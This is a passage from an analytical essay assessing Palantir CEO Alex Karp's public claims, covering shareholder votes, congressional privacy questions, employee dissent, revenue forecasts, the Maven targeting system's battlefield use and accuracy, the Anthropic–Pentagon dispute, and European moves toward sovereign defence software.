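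Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), a group that campaigned for the proposal, calculates that 56% of shareholders other than insiders supported it, including New York City's pension plans and California's CalPERS. That figure looks too high, because the rules in Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) give the three founders just under half of the votes present at a meeting. The 12.47% of all votes that the proposal received would therefore be about a quarter of everyone else's, unless many other shareholders did not vote. The campaigners may have subtracted too many insider votes, because the company's table of insiders' holdings includes about 57 million shares, with ten votes each, that insiders had options to buy but did not yet own. Even a quarter is substantial support against the board's advice, but the founders' votes make a defeat for the board very unlikely. The sisters filed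 the proposal again in October.

### Congress and the "mega-database"

Senator Ron Wyden and nine other Democrats in Congress had raised the question of lawful use in a June 2025 letter to Karp (Senate Finance Committee, 2025). They said they were responding to press reports that Palantir was helping the tax authority build a searchable "mega-database" that other agencies might use. They quoted Karp's talk of violence, which came from an earnings call rather than a shareholder letter.

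Their legal case rests on two laws. The tax code forbids officials to look at a tax return without an authorised purpose, even if they never pass it on. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to publish what they use personal records for, and to sign an agreement before matching them with another agency's. Both laws can apply to contractors. The members asked seven questions, including whether Palantir had refused any request from the administration and whether it had a "red line" that would make it stop work. Moore reports that a Republican congressman, Warren Davidson, was also concerned and called Palantir's platform "dangerous".

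Palantir told EFF that it is not building a master database, that no customer has asked it to consider one, and that each customer's system is separate, with any sharing subject to the Privacy Act. If that is accurate, it answers the central accusation as members of Congress put it. EFF replies that it never alleged a single database and is concerned instead that an agent can search several databases through one screen, which may amount to the same thing for the agent.

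Palantir is vaguer about what work it will refuse. It says it regularly turns down work that conflicts with its values, but it gave no examples in its letter to EFF. The best-known example is the deportation work it declined in 2020, though according to press reports Levine cited, it has since taken on work of that kind.

### The 22-point post of April 2026

In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of *The Technological Republic* on X. The post had 32 million views within days, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The reactions below are to that post, not to a shareholder letter, but the themes are the same, and one phrase about "hollow pluralism" had appeared almost word for word in the November 2025 letter.

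In it, Palantir says Silicon Valley owes America a "moral debt" and should help with defence and violent crime. It wants the United States to consider ending its all-volunteer army so that everyone shares the risk of war, and wants Germany and Japan to rearm. It also calls for competitive pay for public servants, more tolerance of religious belief, and some restraint in celebrating an enemy's defeat. Critics objected most to the claim that some cultures have produced wonders while others have proved "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful".

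Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, called the post "Technofascism pure!" DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that he saw in it a call for a world dominated by an authoritarian United States and controlled by surveillance companies. The label has some basis, because the post combines military power, national culture and contempt for pluralism. But the post does not propose abolishing elections or banning opposition, and the late Charles Rangel, a Democratic congressman, made the same case for conscription. Mudde's conclusion that European governments should stop buying from Palantir doesn't depend on the label, since a government can reasonably hesitate to rely on a supplier that takes sides so openly. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, drew the same conclusion for Britain, saying that Palantir "should be nowhere near our public services".

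The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, reads the post as advertising. He thinks Palantir wants to be the leading weapons maker of the century and uses the passages on culture and religion to signal to the Trump administration that they dislike the same people. Karpf also complains that Palantir never says which values it means to defend.

The commercial motive is easy to believe, but the post was risky advertising. Palantir sells to European governments, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the Democrats' chances in the midterm elections were improving, so it was unclear whether such candour would help or hurt Palantir's government business.

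Palantir's supporters tend to defend its software and say little about the post. Smith reports their argument that the company merely improves the plumbing of unwieldy bureaucracies. The British commentator Rory Stewart accepts the comparison but thinks the real risk is to national sovereignty, because an American supplier could cut Britain off. Smith finds the book's preface more measured than the summary and closer to corporate hype than to prophecy. The plumbing argument may well describe what many customers buy, but it is an awkward defence of Karp, who told shareholders in November 2025 that Palantir was shaping geopolitics.

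### Employees

Some of the sharpest objections come from people who built the software. NPR (2025) reported that in May 2025, 13 former employees condemned Palantir's work with the Trump administration, weeks after ICE agreed to pay the company $30 million for a system to track migrants. The group included engineers, managers and a former member of the privacy and civil liberties team. They said they had joined Palantir believing in a code of conduct under which the software should protect the vulnerable.

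Current staff raised similar doubts on the company's Slack in January 2026, after federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis. "In my opinion ICE are the bad guys," one wrote, according to a Wired report cited by Futurism. The same employee also asked what would happen if a future Democratic administration cancelled the contracts. Another asked for an explanation of the company's involvement.

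Karp had given his general answer a few months earlier. He told Mathews that nobody at Palantir has to share his views on Ukraine, ICE or Israel, and that employees regularly criticised those views on Slack. Many companies would not tolerate such open criticism, and he deserves credit for allowing it. But the freedom to disagree does not give employees a say over which contracts the company signs. According to Gizmodo, Karp also said on the November 2025 earnings call that he kept Palantir "tribal and cultish" by hiring only "the right people", which suggests some limit to the disagreement he wants.

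The open letter and the Slack messages don't show how widespread the dissent is. The members of Congress had asked Karp how many employees had quit over the administration's work since January 2025. That number would help readers judge whether Levine was right to call the dissent a risk to the business.

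## Have the claims about AI's strategic role held up?

Some of Karp's claims are much easier to check than others. A sales forecast can be compared with actual sales, but a warning about nuclear war may be sound even if no war follows.

| Claim | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. commercial revenue will reach $400 million in 2022 | May 2022 | Not borne out; a year early |
| The world underestimates the nuclear risk in Eastern Europe | May 2022 | Untestable so far |
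| Demand for AI platforms is surging | February 2024 | Borne out for Palantir |
| Nearly all valuable AI workflows, above all in battle, run on Palantir | May 2026 | Partly; "nearly all" is too strong |
| Silicon Valley shirks national defence | 2020 onwards | Partly; fair in 2018, mostly outdated now |
| Europe is falling behind by hesitating over such software | November 2022 onwards | Partly; the sales gap is real, the explanation doubtful |

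### The forecasts of May 2022

Karp predicted in May 2022 that Palantir's U.S. commercial revenue would double for a third year running and reach $400 million, Marquardt reported. Revenue was $335 million, 16% short of his prediction, after growing by about two thirds. Part of the earlier growth had come from start-ups that Palantir had invested in and that had agreed to buy its software. Several soon ran out of money, which probably contributed to the shortfall.

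In his February 2023 letter, Karp compared U.S. commercial revenue of $335 million in 2022 with $38 million in 2018, a base year that makes the growth look enormous. Palantir opened its press release on the same results with its first quarterly profit, of $31 million. Karp was right that U.S. commercial revenue would keep growing, but he got the year wrong. It passed $400 million in 2023, and the company expects more than $3.5 billion in 2026.

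The May 2022 letter began with the war in Ukraine. "The world significantly underestimates the threat of nuclear conflict in Eastern Europe," Karp wrote, and he wanted any intervention to be limited for that reason. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in the war since, but this is weak evidence against him. If a sceptic had put the risk at 1% and Karp had put it at 10%, they would have given 99% and 90% chances of no nuclear strike, so the absence of one favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1.

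Some evidence supports Karp. In *War* (2024), the journalist Bob Woodward reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon if its army around Kherson faced collapse. But Karp also claimed that the world underestimated the danger, and he gave no figure for either the danger or the world's estimate of it. In an AP-NORC poll of March 2022, close to half of Americans were already very concerned that Russia would target their country with nuclear weapons. The danger was real, but it isn't clear that people were underestimating it. Russian records of how close the leadership came to using a weapon would help show how great the danger was, if historians ever gain access to them.

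### Demand for AI platforms

Karp was right about demand for his own product. In February 2024 he wrote that demand for AI platforms was surging across industries. Palantir had just reported quarterly revenue of $608 million, up 20% in a year. By the third quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue was $2.313 billion, about 3.8 times as much. Sales to American companies rose fastest and reached $984 million, compared with $953 million to the American government.

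Total contract value, which counts contracts signed in the quarter, grew much more slowly. Gerut reported that it rose 6% to $2.9 billion and that the American commercial part rose 11% to $1.5 billion. Palantir signed about $1.25 of contracts for every dollar of revenue it earned in the quarter, down from about $2.30 a year earlier. If that ratio keeps falling, revenue growth will eventually have to slow, because revenue comes from contracts signed earlier.

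The comparison is a little harsh because new contracts had more than doubled in the third quarter of 2025. Customers may also be starting small and expanding quickly. According to 6ix, an industrial materials company went from a pilot of nearly $3 million to a contract worth $29 million a year within about a quarter. Even so, Palantir's forecast of roughly $2.65 billion in fourth-quarter revenue implies slightly slower growth, at about 88% from a year earlier compared with 96% in the third quarter. The company beat its third-quarter forecast by about 7%, so the slowdown may not happen.

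Much of Palantir's growth comes from existing customers. Its 20 largest customers paid an average of $146 million over twelve months, up 76% from the year before, and account for about 40% of revenue. The number of deals worth at least $1 million rose only from 204 to 212 in a year. Large customers buying more is good evidence that the software works for them, but much weaker evidence for Karp's prediction that every industry will be remade, which also requires wide adoption.

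Palantir's sales are also a poor measure of Western power. On the August 2026 earnings call, Sankar said Palantir's revenue from the Pentagon over the past year was less than 0.25% of the Pentagon's budget, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. The figure suggests that Palantir has room to grow. It could also mean that such software is cheap for what it does, or that the armed forces still rely on other things for nearly all their strength. Revenue does not show which is true, because a tool's price does not measure its effect in war. Moreover, the West gains from military AI only if its armies use it better than their rivals do, and Palantir's accounts do not show how well the Chinese army uses it.

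### AI on the battlefield

Karp reportedly went further in his May 2026 letter, claiming that nearly all AI workflows of value, "especially on the battlefield", run on Palantir. A workflow here is a chain of steps, such as spotting a vehicle in a satellite image, checking it against other reports and reporting it to a commander. The wording comes from a repost of the letter, so it is safer to test the general claim than the exact phrasing.

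The words "of value" make the claim hard to refute. Star-Telegram's *Palantir CEO warns 'AI slop' competitors* reports that on the same quarter's earnings call, Karp repeatedly used "AI slop" to describe what he thinks most competitors sell. If everything that runs on other software counts as slop, no rival system could prove him wrong. The claim is testable only if "value" means something an outsider can check, such as whether an army relies on a system in war.

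By that standard Palantir has a strong case. The Pentagon has adopted the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for Project Maven, as its core military software and used it in this year's war with Iran, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post in November 2026. Ukraine has used it widely against Russia. NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, said he had yet to find anything else that could combine and interpret such varied data as flexibly. Sankar's own figures also support the case. He said in May that use of Maven had quadrupled in twelve months, and in August that more than 25,000 developers were working on it.

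Maven puts satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and officers check them, choose a weapon and pass on the order in the same system. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The researchers compared staffing and speed but did not assess whether the targets were the right ones.

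The record on accuracy is worse. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's models did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The models have probably improved a lot since then, but armies rarely publish such figures.

The Iran campaign is the hardest test of these claims so far. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The Washington Post reported that Maven, which used Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. On the first day, 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the mistake to outdated target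 data.

None of this establishes that AI chose the school. But software that combines data quickly is an advantage only if people can check its output at the same pace. It will pass on an old record as fast as a new one, and officers who must approve hundreds of targets in a day have little time to look closely at any of them.

Claude's part in the campaign also complicates the idea that the work runs "on Palantir", because other firms make the language models and much of the image recognition. Karp can fairly claim credit for the difficult work of building the software that connects them to the data, but a shareholder could easily think he is claiming more.

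A good deal of military AI has nothing to do with Palantir. Ukraine built its own system, Delta, which gives troops a shared map of the front. Some Ukrainian drones use image recognition to steer themselves over the last stretch after jamming cuts the pilot's link. Israel's army developed its own targeting systems for the war in Gaza, and the German company Helsing unveiled a competitor to Maven, called Clarity, in November 2026. Palantir is probably the leading supplier of this kind of software to Western armies, but "nearly all" overstates its role.

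### Silicon Valley and the Pentagon

Karp's complaint that Silicon Valley avoids defence work had a solid basis in 2018. Google was supplying image recognition for Project Maven to help analysts review drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

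The large AI companies have since reversed almost all of this. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to them through Palantir. Google withdrew its pledge on weapons in February 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Palantir nevertheless wrote in its April 2026 post that Silicon Valley owes the country "a moral debt".

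The best recent evidence for Karp's claims is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In early rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

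Karp's worry is reasonable, because an army can't be sure its tools will be available when it needs them if a supplier can veto lawful uses. But Anthropic is an odd example of a company that shirks. It put its model on classified networks before its main rivals did, and American forces were using that model in Iran during the dispute. Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run weapons alone, a technical judgement that a model's maker is well placed to make. The Pentagon also had alternatives, since OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

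The dispute also caused trouble for Palantir. Reuters reported in March that the company had built parts of Maven's workflows with Claude and would have to replace them. Maven is Palantir's most important military product, and it had the kind of dependence on a language model maker that Karp advises institutions to avoid.

Some employees still have reservations about military work. In February 2026, hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. Unlike the Google employees of 2018, they were not asking their companies to leave military work altogether. The argument has largely moved from whether to work with the Pentagon to the conditions for doing so, and Karp's description of Silicon Valley does not reflect this change.

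### Europe and sovereign AI

In his November 2022 letter, Karp listed Germany among the countries that had fallen behind in adopting new software, and he has since blamed slow adoption in other European countries and in Canada. His tone has sharpened, and Oren (2026) reported in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* on 1 December that he had accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology.

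Palantir does sell far more in America than abroad. American customers supplied 84% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and American revenue grew 119% in a year. Revenue from the rest of the world grew by roughly a quarter over the same period, to about $376 million. But these figures cover only one company. They would not include a German ministry's purchase of AI from a German supplier, so Palantir's low sales in Europe do not prove that Europe is slow to adopt AI.

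Several European governments have chosen to work with Palantir. NATO bought Maven in 2025, and Britain's defence ministry signed a partnership worth up to £750 million in September of that year. France's domestic intelligence agency renewed its contract for three years in December 2025. Palantir's contract with Britain's health service is more contentious. On 1 October 2026, protesters gathered outside the company's London office to urge the government to use a break clause.

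Other decisions have gone against the company. By June 2026 governments were reviewing their Palantir contracts, according to Euronews' *Warum sich Europas Regierungen von Palantir abwenden* (2026). In July the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed a declaration on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence (Stanciuc, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*, 2026). They named Arcadia, a French military AI platform, as the starting point. France plans to have a version ready for field use by mid-2027. The Netherlands, which uses some Palantir software, wants a European alternative within two years.

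Germany's armed forces have been the most explicit about the trade-off between capability and national control. In September they were examining offers from 30 companies for software to analyse battlefield data and planned to introduce a system in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). By November they had a shortlist without Palantir. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the remaining candidates could not match Palantir's capabilities, but would keep data under national control and meet about 80% of the need within a year.

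Whether that is reckless depends on what the missing 20% contains and how likely an American supplier is to fail or withdraw, neither of which is public. German officials have reason to be cautious, since Washington is scaling back its forces in Europe. In November Ukraine, which relies on the American company SpaceX for satellite communications, reported disruptions to its access along the entire front. An army may be better off with somewhat worse software that it controls than with excellent software that somebody else can switch off. In a war that started next year, though, having the better software could easily matter more.

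European governments are following Karp's own advice about suppliers in their dealings with Palantir, so he is in a weak position to object. They also apply it to each other. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*, reported on internal notes seen by Politico in which the German government worried that Arcadia would replace an American dependency with a French one. The Western unity Karp calls for looks difficult even between France and Germany, which have just signed a declaration.

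Critics also say Palantir's software is hard to stop using. The Next Web called Palantir "the company that owns the pipes", and the Ukrainian site iPress, summarising a Politico article, reported that technical superiority and years of work with European clients had made its software practically irreplaceable. Rivals such as Thales and ChapsVision remain scattered and smaller.

Palantir replies that customers own their data and can export it through the software's open formats and interfaces. On the 2026 third-quarter call, the company also quoted an executive of the American health contractor OptumServe, who said that sovereignty "doesn't mean that we have to build everything ourselves". This point is sensible, since no government makes all its own chips.

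The reply covers the data but not what the customer has built on top of it. A customer spends years defining its objects, permissions and procedures inside Palantir's system and training staff to use them. It can export a table of ammunition stocks in an afternoon, but another supplier could need many months to rebuild the process forty units use to request ammunition and the rules on who may approve those requests. Before renewing a contract, a government could find out how long this takes by paying a competitor to rebuild one working process from the exported data.
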